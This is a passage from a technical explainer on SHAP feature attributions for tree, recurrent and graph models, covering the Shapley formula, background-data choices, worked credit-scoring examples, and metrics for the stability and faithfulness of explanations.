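# SHAP explanations of tree, recurrent and graph models: how stable and faithful they are, and how to check them before use

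## What SHAP computes

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives every input feature a number, positive or negative, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average output over some reference data. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the method on a formula from game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

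Lending is a typical use. A US bank that refuses a credit application must be able to tell the applicant the specific reasons, and if a model scored the application, the reasons have to come from the model. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this developed at Wells Fargo. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the bank declines anyone above a threshold. To explain a refusal, the bank picks a reference point on the approved side of the threshold and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the score at that point among the features. The features with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

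If the model multiplies each feature by a weight $b_k$ and adds up the results, the difference is easy to divide: feature $k$ accounts for $b_k(x_k^D - x_k^A)$, where $D$ marks the declined applicant and $A$ the approved reference. An interaction term such as $b_{12}x_1x_2$ depends on both features, so the bank needs a rule for splitting it. Nair and colleagues change $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second, then reverse the order, and average each feature's effect over the two orders, which is the Shapley formula for two players. Feature 1's share of the interaction is then $b_{12}(x_1^D - x_1^A)(x_2^D + x_2^A)/2$.

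### The formula

Lloyd Shapley's original problem was about people. Several players earn something together, any subset of them could have earned some amount without the rest, and the task is to pay each player a fair part of the total. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates the solution to 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later summed it up as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. In a model with a set $N$ of $n$ features, the features take the place of the employees:

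$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, and $S$ is a coalition, meaning any subset of the other features. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. The term in square brackets is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$.

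The fraction weights each set $S$ by the probability that, when features are added one at a time in random order, those before $i$ are exactly the ones in $S$. This happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all orders. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for adding $i$ first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where it is added second, and 1/3 for adding it last.

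The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at thirty features, so explainers such as Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP rely on sampling or on shortcuts specific to one type of model.

### Filling in what is absent

A model trained on twenty columns cannot run on seven, so Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$, written $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. With no features known, this expectation is the base value $E[f(z)]$, and the SHAP values account for the difference between it and the actual prediction. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, Lundberg and Lee also offered a simplification that treats the features as independent.

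In practice, the simplification works as follows. The analyst picks $K$ rows of data, the background data. For each coalition the software builds $K$ artificial inputs, keeping the applicant's own values for the features in $S$ and copying the rest from a background row $z^{(k)}$. The coalition value is the average output:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

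Chen and colleagues call the result marginal Shapley values. With a single background row, they are called baseline Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values follow Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which draws the missing features only from values that could plausibly occur with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, which is never the case in credit data.

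Marginal filling produces records that cannot exist, such as one applicant's card balance and credit limit combined with another's utilisation, which is the ratio of the two. Conditional filling can credit a feature that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example in which the function is $y^2$, the input is $x=5, y=5$, and every other row has $x=1$ and a small $y$. Knowing that $x=5$ identifies the row as well as knowing that $y=5$, so the two features split the credit equally although $x$ does not appear in the function. Chen and colleagues report the same effect in a real mortality model, where conditional values gave high importance to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. They recommend marginal values for learning what the model computes, and conditional values for learning what information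 its output depends on.

The method used to fill in missing features is part of the definition of a SHAP value. In statistical terms, two analysts who use different background distributions are estimating different quantities (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*).

### A worked example

Take an invented credit model with three features: whether the applicant uses more than half of the available credit ($u$, 1 or 0), the number of missed payments ($m$), and whether the credit history is short ($s$, 1 or 0). The score is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of default:

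$$f = -5 + 3u + m + 2us$$

A short credit history adds risk only for people who also use their credit heavily. The applicant has heavy use, one missed payment and a short history, and scores 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of default. The background data consist of two people with long histories and no missed payments. Person A, who uses little credit, scores −5, and Person B, who uses a lot, scores −2. The baseline is their average score, −3.5.

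| Features taken from the applicant | Rest from A | Rest from B | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| utilisation | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| missed payments | −4 | −1 | −2.5 |
| history | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| utilisation, missed payments | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| utilisation, history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| missed payments, history | −4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding utilisation first moves the coalition value from −3.5 to −2, a change of 1.5. Adding it after missed payments also gives 1.5. After history it gives 2.5, and after both it gives 2.5 again. The weighted average is

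$$\phi_u = \tfrac{1}{3}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2.5) = 2.0$$

The same steps give 1.5 for history and 1.0 for missed payments. The three values sum to 4.5, which is the prediction minus the baseline, 1 − (−3.5). A letter that ranked reasons by these values would name utilisation first.

Now drop person B and keep only A as background. Utilisation gets 4, history 1 and missed payments 1, which sum to 6, the distance from −5 to 1. With only B, utilisation gets 0, because B uses credit just as heavily as the applicant, while history gets 2 and missed payments 1. The model and the applicant are the same in all three calculations, yet the leading reason has moved from utilisation to history. (The first set of values is the average of the other two. Marginal SHAP is always an average of single-row explanations.)

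The effect is also large in less artificial settings. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained each declined applicant against 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. In one case, chosen because the shift was so pronounced, the applicant was using 53% of the available credit. The random references also averaged 53%, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. The similar references averaged 27%, and revolving credit contributed 1.14 and became the leading reason.

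SHAP values also depend on whether the model's output is a logit or a probability. In the example, the baseline of −3.5 on the logit scale corresponds to a default probability of 2.9%, but the average of A's and B's probabilities is 6.3%. SHAP values on the two scales therefore have different baselines and can rank features differently.

The averaging also divides joint effects among the features involved. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log odds, though neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley split gives 2 each to history and utilisation, so a letter with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation entry alone would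 lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. Measuring each feature by removing it alone can also mislead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit.

### What the axioms guarantee

Much of the case for SHAP rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an additive explanation should have, and only the Shapley formula satisfies all three. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the contributions sum to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its SHAP value is at least as large too. Game theorists usually state the axioms a little differently, using symmetry (interchangeable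 players get equal shares), linearity (the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares) and the dummy property (a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing).

Once the analyst has fixed $v$ by choosing the model and the way of filling in absent features, exactly one set of contributions satisfies the axioms. The theorem does not determine which $v$ to use, and in the worked example all three rankings satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the multiplicity of possible games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one SHAP variant. That is a little harsh, since the guarantee that the numbers add up is useful to anyone checking a calculation. But the guarantee covers one model and one background, and does not determine what SHAP will give for another. Consistency is the only property that compares two models, and it applies only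 when the feature's contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in the other. A retrained model may not meet that condition.

### From one case to a ranking

A SHAP value applies to a single prediction. To describe the whole model, analysts compute SHAP values for many cases and average each feature's absolute values, which gives its global importance. Here are three applicants under the invented model, again with A and B as background. The second has light credit use, a long history and no missed payments; the third has light use, a short history and three missed payments.

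| | Utilisation | Missed payments | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Applicant 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant 3 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Utilisation ranks first overall, but for the third applicant it lowers the score, while missed payments raise it. If the values were averaged with their signs, utilisation would average −0.5 because the values for applicants 1 and 3 cancel out. Similarly, in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the age of the credit file had an average signed contribution of −0.02 among declined applicants but was still the leading reason for 5% of them. A global ranking can document a model, but it should not be used to explain to an individual applicant why the bank declined them.

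### Three families of model

The formula applies to any function that turns inputs into a number. Model types differ in how that function works and in what counts as a feature.

The input to a tree model is normally one row of a table, and each column is a feature. A decision tree applies a series of tests to feature values ("more than two missed payments?") and ends in a number. A tree ensemble combines many such trees, often hundreds. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs, while gradient boosting adds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

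A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the last thirty payments on a card, one step at a time. It carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next as a summary of the earlier steps. The payment amount is an input at each of the thirty steps, and SHAP can assign a separate value to each occurrence.

A graph network works on items and the links between them, for example transactions joined by a shared card or device. Each layer updates an item's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a transaction's fraud score depends on transactions up to two links away. Making a feature "absent" can mean replacing one of the transaction's own values or removing one of its neighbours.

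## How stability is measured

The invented credit model has only three features, so its SHAP values can be computed exactly, and a second calculation reproduces every digit. But replacing person A with person B as the only background row cut utilisation's SHAP value from 4 to 0. The explanation is stable when the calculation is repeated but not when the background row changes, so a claim such as "stability 0.95" is meaningless unless it specifies what was changed.

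### Five sources of variation

| What changes | What stays fixed | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer run | Model, background data, case | Did the software draw enough samples? |
| Background data | Model, case | How much do the reasons depend on the reference people? |
| Trained model (new random seed) | Training data, background data, cases | Would a rebuilt model give the same reasons? |
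| Sample of cases | Model, background data | Would other cases produce the same global ranking? |
| Input (small noise) | Model, background data | Would a nearly identical applicant get the same reasons? |

An explainer that samples coalitions gives slightly different SHAP values on each run, and the differences shrink as it draws more samples. An exact algorithm such as TreeSHAP gives the same values every time, so a perfect rerun score for it is uninformative. More computation does not remove differences caused by changing the background dataset, because each background defines its own SHAP values.

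Published tests often change the run and the background together. Hwang and colleagues vary an "explainer seed" that selects the background rows, but the seed does not control all of Kernel SHAP's coalition sampling, so they do not attribute all the variation to the background. Uddin's (2026) study of card-fraud models, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, compares two runs of Expected Gradients that use different seeds and different backgrounds. Expected Gradients explains neural networks by averaging gradients over randomly drawn background rows.

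Retraining changes the model being explained. Two random seeds can produce models that are almost equally accurate but compute different functions, and SHAP may describe both correctly. Low stability across retraining is therefore not evidence of a faulty explainer, though it still matters to a bank that rebuilds its model every year and must defend the reasons it gives. Cross-validation changes the training rows and test cases as well as the model. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, compares SHAP rankings across five folds.

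The sample of cases affects only global importance. *φ-Table* (2025) tests this effect by comparing rankings from 50, 100 and 300 cases with a ranking from up to 600. The April 2026 version of Uddin's study measured "SHAP stability" on 30 random subsamples of 200 test transactions each. This procedure does not retrain the model, so a bank could not infer from even a perfect score whether next year's model will rank the features the same way. The revision reports separate results for retraining, explainer runs, samples of cases and input noise.

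Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) point out in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* that much of the older literature uses "stability" for the last row of the table, similar explanations for similar inputs. Uddin tests this by adding random noise worth 1% of a column's standard deviation to 139 continuous columns, leaving categories and yes/no columns unchanged. An explanation may rightly change under such a test if the model itself is unstable near that input. For example, the invented credit model checks whether utilisation exceeds 50%. If an applicant's recorded use slips from 50.5% to 49.5%, the default probability drops from 73% to under 2%, and utilisation's SHAP value goes from 2.0 to −2.0.

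A stability score can also compare either explanations of single cases or global feature rankings, and the two comparisons can give different results. If retraining shifts attribution from utilisation to missed payments for half the applicants and does the reverse for the other half, the global ranking could stay the same even though every applicant's letter changed.

### Kendall's W

Kendall's W scores the agreement among any number of rankings. In a SHAP test, each ranking may come from one run, one retrained model or one sample of cases. With $m$ rankings of $n$ features, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that feature $i$ receives and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

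$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

When all the rankings agree, the rank sums spread out as far as they can and W is 1. When every feature ends up with the same sum, W is 0. Take three runs that rank four features:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average rank sum is 7.5. The squared deviations are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, which add up to 35, so

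$$W = \frac{12 \times 35}{9 \times 60} = 0.78$$

Run 3 has a different top feature and run 2 has a different pair in the top two, even though many readers would call 0.78 good agreement.

### Comparing rankings in pairs

The other common measures compare two rankings at a time. Spearman correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between a feature's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

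Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. B and C each differ by one place between runs 1 and 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

W is a rescaled average of the Spearman correlations over all pairs of rankings. If that average is $\bar\rho$, then $W = (1 + (m-1)\bar\rho)/m$. The rescaling makes W hard to compare across studies. An average Spearman correlation of 0.67 becomes a W of 0.83 with two rankings, 0.78 with three and 0.67 with a hundred. Unrelated rankings average a W of one half when there are two of them and one third when there are three. (Kendall's tau, a different statistic that often appears beside Spearman's, counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite order, and divides by the number of pairs. For runs 1 and 2 it is 0.67.)

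Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-ranked features in each list. It divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Run 1 has A and B in its top two and run 2 has A and C, so they share one feature out of three and the overlap is 0.33. Some papers report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus this figure, so a higher value means less agreement.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also concentrates on the top of the list but has no sharp cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, where two engines may return different documents. At each depth $d$, let $A_d$ be the share of the first $d$ places that the two lists have in common, regardless of order. RBO is a weighted average of these shares, and the weights shrink by a factor $p$ at every step down. When both lists contain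 the same $n$ features, as SHAP rankings do, it comes to

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1}A_d + p^{\,n}$$

A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. Hwang and colleagues set $p = 1 - 1/n$, which is 0.75 for four features. The three runs then compare as follows:

| Pair | Spearman | Top-2 overlap | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Runs 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
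| Runs 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The features ranked second and third in run 1 trade places in run 2, while those ranked first and second trade places in run 3. Spearman correlation with run 1 is the same in both cases. Top-2 overlap drops only for run 2, because only that swap crosses the cut-off. RBO is lower for run 3 because the change is higher in the ranking. Top-2 overlap suits a bank that lists two reasons in no particular order, while RBO suits an analyst who investigates the leading feature first.

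The parameter $p$ also needs to be reported, because lowering it to 0.5 reduces the average RBO in the example from 0.77 to 0.58. With $p = 1 - 1/n$, the final term alone contributes 0.32 for four features and approaches 0.37 for long lists, so RBO between two complete rankings never gets near zero, however much they disagree.

### What the bottom of the list does to the score

Feature D comes last in all three runs, and W for the other three features is only 0.44. If six more features always take places 5 to 10 in the same order, W rises to 0.99, while the average top-2 overlap stays at 0.56 because the top two places in each run are unchanged. Coolen-Maturi (2014), in *A New Weighted Rank Coefficient of Concordance*, traces the problem to W's equal weighting of all ranks and proposes a coefficient that is more sensitive to the top ones.

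Real models have many such features. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 tree ensembles on the same credit-card data with different seeds. The models' SHAP rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.9775, although one of the 79 features took 25 different ranks, between 15th and 61st. An indicator for an eight-month payment delay ranked last in all 100 models.

Low-ranked features can also lower W. Suppose a model has 50 features, and three runs agree exactly on the first four. The other 46 have SHAP values so close to zero that sampling noise puts them in random order. W then averages about 0.48, even though an explanation that names four or fewer reasons would be the same in every run. Whether the low-ranked features raise or lower W depends on whether their order is fixed or random, which has little to do with the features anyone reads about. Uddin reduces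 this effect by computing W over the 30 most important of 445 columns, which makes the cutoff of 30 part of the score's definition.

Swapping two neighbouring features also lowers Spearman correlation more in a short list, by 0.2 among four features compared with about 0.00002 among 79. In the intrusion-detection study, the correlation between folds was 0.84 to 0.94 over all features but 0.57 to 0.66 over a subset of 7 to 12. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy* attributes the lower correlation partly to features of similar importance swapping ranks.

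Ties also need a rule, because a tree ensemble gives a marginal SHAP value of exactly zero to any column that no tree uses, and the software still has to order those columns. If the six extra features in the example all have SHAP values of zero, sorting them by column number gives the W of 0.99 above. Giving each of them the average rank, 7.5, yields 0.77 from the plain formula and 0.98 after the standard correction for ties, which reduces the denominator. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) reports a similar effect in search rankings, where breaking ties by document ID inflates RBO because tied documents land in the same order in both lists. Hwang and colleagues' code leaves tied features in whatever order the sorting routine returns.

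### Distances and near-ties

Some studies compare the SHAP values themselves instead of their ranks, usually by the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i')^2}$. Suppose one run gives features A, B, C and D the values 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and a second run gives 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.01. The distance is only about 0.03, but the top feature changes from A to C. If the second run had instead raised A to 0.21 and changed nothing else, the distance would be 0.10 and the ranking would stay the same. Distance measures the size of the changes but ignores the gaps between features, so a small change can reorder the leading features when their values are close. When Hwang and colleagues reran Kernel SHAP on credit data, they found small distances together with changed top-three lists.

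Rank measures can miss changes of sign, because analysts normally rank features by absolute value. For the applicant whose credit use slipped below 50%, utilisation had the largest absolute value both before and after, so top-1 overlap would be perfect. The distance between the two explanations is 4.1, mostly because utilisation's contribution changed sign.

Nor does a change of rank always deserve attention. If two features have values of 0.101 and 0.100, their order may be an accident of sampling. Conti and colleagues deal with this by running the explainer 50 times on each case and estimating a distribution of values for each feature. They then score how far apart two distributions lie, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. For two bell curves of equal width the score is

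$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two averages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across runs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation scores 0.55, and a gap of four scores 0.98. From these scores they define k-stability, the largest $k$ for which every two features among the top $k$ are at least a chosen threshold apart. On simulated data, k-stability fell as they packed more features into the same range of importance, as one would expect.

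This is more useful than a single coefficient because the analyst can see how many reasons the ranking can support. But it covers only the source of variation in the runs, so fifty reruns of one model give no information about the next model. A gap of 0.0001 also counts as complete separation if every run reproduces it, so the analyst still has to look at the SHAP values to judge whether the difference between two reasons is large enough to matter.

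## How faithfulness and sufficiency are measured

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model responds to. Stability tests don't measure this, since an explainer that always listed the features in alphabetical order would get a perfect score on every one, whatever the model did. The usual test of faithfulness is to replace the features at the top of the explanation, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes.

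*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines the two standard scores for explanations of text classifiers, where each explanation is a set of words from the text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when those words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when all the other words are deleted. If the model relied on the chosen words, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small.

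They measured agreement with human judgement separately from both scores. On film reviews, a network's attention weights, which set how much each word counts inside the network, agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked. But LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, chose words with higher comprehensiveness, 0.19 against 0.13. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, make the same distinction for medical scans, where a heat map can cover the tumour while the classifier relies on something else in the image.

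### The formulas on the logit scale

For card transactions, Uddin's *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* fills the removed columns with values from a random training row $b$ and measures the change in the logit. Let $T$ be the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest and $N$ the set of all features. Then

$$C_k = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f(b_T,\, x_{N\setminus T})\bigr], \qquad S_k = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f(x_T,\, b_{N\setminus T})\bigr]$$

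where $C_k$ is comprehensiveness, $S_k$ is sufficiency and $\mathbb{E}_b$ is an average over background rows, 16 of them in this study. The total effect to be explained is $\Delta = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b[f(b)]$, the distance from the baseline to the prediction. Dividing by it puts models with different logit ranges on one scale:

$$NC_k = \frac{\text{mean}(s\,C_k)}{\text{mean}\,|\Delta|}, \qquad NS_k = \frac{\text{mean}(s\,S_k)}{\text{mean}\,|\Delta|}$$

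The means run over cases, and $s$ is the sign of $\Delta$.

Suppose a transaction has a logit of 2.0 and the baseline is −1.0, so $\Delta$ is 3.0. Replacing the top ten features lowers the logit to 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and normalised comprehensiveness is 1.5/3.0 = 0.50. Keeping only those ten and replacing the rest gives a logit of 1.0, so sufficiency is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and normalised sufficiency is 1.0/3.0 = 0.33.

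In a purely additive model, the two normalised scores would sum to 1, because each feature's effect would count in exactly one of them. Here they sum to 0.83. The remaining 0.17, or half a logit, is lost only when both groups of features are replaced, which happens when either group can supply the same information. A sum above 1 means that the groups have a joint effect, which is lost when either one is replaced.

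The sign $s$ is needed because the logits of legitimate transactions usually lie below the baseline, so replacing their important features raises the prediction and makes $C_k$ negative. Without $s$, fraud and legitimate cases would cancel. Dividing one average by another, instead of averaging the ratios, also keeps cases close to the baseline from distorting the score. For example, if one case has $\Delta = 3$ and $C_k = 1.5$ and another has $\Delta = 0.1$ and $C_k = 0.5$, the average of the two ratios is 2.75, which is useless as a share, while the ratio of the averages is 0.65.

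The SHAP calculation already contains both scores if the test uses the same background rows as the explainer. They are $C_k = v(N) - v(N\setminus T)$ and $S_k = v(N) - v(T)$, where $v$ is the coalition value, $N$ is the set of all features and $T$ is the set of the top $k$. For the invented credit applicant, utilisation had the largest SHAP value. The coalition value is 1 with all three features, −1.5 without utilisation and −2 with utilisation alone. This gives $C_1 = 2.5$ and $S_1 = 3$, compared with a total effect of 4.5.

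### Choices that move the score

Replacing every feature gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 for any ranking, even an alphabetical one, so a score means little without $k$, the number of features replaced. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, an average known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Uddin reports scores for $k$ = 5, 10, 20 and 50 separately, which is more useful to a team whose analysts see ten features, because the team can look at the score for $k$ = 10.

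The score also depends on how widely the model spreads its decision. At $k$ = 10, a perfect explanation reaches a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 if the model uses ten features equally, but only 0.10 if it uses a hundred equally. Dividing by $|\Delta|$ does not remove this dependence, so a tree ensemble that scores higher than a recurrent network may have better explanations or may only rely on fewer columns. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the attainable limits of the score differ between models, which can make comparisons misleading. It proposes a score normalised for these limits, though computing it takes a lot of computation.

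Replacement values matter at least as much. In the credit example, each SHAP explanation does better on the removal test when the replacement values come from its own background. Person B uses credit as heavily as the applicant. With B as the only background row, SHAP ranks history first, and replacing history lowers the logit by 2 while replacing utilisation leaves it unchanged. With both A and B as background, SHAP ranks utilisation first, and replacing it lowers the logit by 2.5, compared with 2 for history.

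Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models. Take $f = 3a + b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 5, which favours methods that multiply the weight by the input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 1.5 on average for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, which favours methods that use only the weight. They also scored more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier on over 2,000 pictures, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement used for the original feature values.

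The score also depends on whether the output is measured in log-odds or probability. In the worked example, the fall in log-odds from 2.0 to 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.62. A larger fall, from 8 to 5, lowers the probability by less than 0.01. A probability-based score for an explanation of a very confident prediction would therefore be close to zero.

Some studies measure the drop in the model's overall accuracy instead of averaging over cases. The April 2026 version of *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) used the AUC for its tree and recurrent models. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if replacing ten features lowered every transaction's logit by 1.5. A model that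 guesses has an AUC of 0.5, so "0.5 retained" means that the model no longer ranks frauds above legitimate transactions better than chance.

Uddin and Aziz defined sufficiency as performance retained, so that higher is better, which is the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention. (They also scored their graph network by probability, and one of their retained AUCs is −0.0014, a value that no AUC can take.) A reader has to check the direction every time:

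| Score | Procedure | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Replace the top $k$, measure the drop | Higher |
| Sufficiency as a drop | Replace all but the top $k$, measure the drop | Lower |
| Sufficiency as retention | Replace all but the top $k$, measure what remains | Higher |
| Deletion AUC | Replace features one after another, from the top | Lower |
| Insertion AUC | Restore features one after another, from the top | Higher |

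In the last two rows, AUC means the area under the curve of the model's output or confidence as features are removed or added back. It is a different measure from the classifier's AUC.

Fraud and legitimate cases also need separate scores. For a fraud, comprehensiveness measures how much of the alert comes from the columns an analyst would see, while for a legitimate payment it measures how much those columns kept the score low. Only 3.4% of the test transactions in the revised study are frauds, so an average over all of them would almost entirely reflect legitimate payments. The ranking of models can also differ between the two groups, as the graph network scored above the recurrent one on legitimate transactions but not on frauds.

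Finally, a score needs to be compared with the score for randomly chosen features. Ten random columns out of 445 removed about 2% of the tree model's fraud-case effect, so almost all of its comprehensiveness came from the ranking. This comparison can also reveal a weak explanation. In one of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets of short sentence pairs, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.11, barely above 0.08 for random rankings, while LIME reached 0.44. Attention also had worse sufficiency than random rankings, at 0.58 compared with 0.49 (lower is better).

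### The objection about implausible inputs

The removal test creates the same impossible records as marginal SHAP, such as a card balance that contradicts the utilisation ratio. The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary. A large drop could then mean that the feature was important or only that the input was strange, a problem Hooker and colleagues raised for images in 2019. An explainer and a removal test that share a background can therefore give matching results that are both wrong about how the model behaves on real customers.

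*AttributionLab* (2023) tests the objection on artificial networks and data for which the correct explanation is known in advance. Removal scores ranked explanation methods much less accurately when the networks received inputs unlike any in their training data.

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with ROAR, a procedure that replaces the supposedly important features in both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures the drop in accuracy. Because the new model has learned from altered records, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But it is not the model that made the decision. If balance and utilisation carry the same information, the new model can use one in place of the other and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied heavily on the missing feature. ROAR is therefore a reasonable test of whether an explainer finds informative features in general,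 but a poor test of the explanation in a particular refusal letter. Another option is to blank out inputs at random during the original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked text during training.

Another option is to replace the removed values with more plausible ones. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI in vehicles, uses ROAD, which estimates the removed values by linear imputation, adds noise and needs no retraining. But Picard and colleagues found that every existing replacement they tried, including filling the missing region with an inpainting model, either left information in the image or pushed the image away from the training data. They then generated a replacement image for each classifier, optimised to leave the classifier's last internal layer at zero, which improved the trade-off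 between these two problems.

For tables, the equivalent is conditional replacement, as in conditional Shapley values. It depends on a model of how the columns vary together, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the explanation inherits that model's errors. Even with a perfect model of the data, conditional replacement can make a feature appear unused when the prediction depends on it. A card's balance and limit determine its utilisation, so replacing utilisation conditionally puts the same number back, and comprehensiveness is zero even for a credit model that uses only utilisation.

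### Testing the metrics against known answers

With synthetic data, the right explanation can be known. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees to predict a number from the circles, squares and crosses in artificial images. A tree's prediction follows a path of tests on single pixels, so they took the pixels on that path as the true explanation, weighted by the criterion the tree uses to choose its splits. They then scored these explanations with four metrics. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate check whether attributions rise and fall with the changes in the model's output when pixels are replaced. Region perturbation replaces the most important areas in order, and infidelity is the squared error between the changes predicted from the attributions and the actual changes.

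| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

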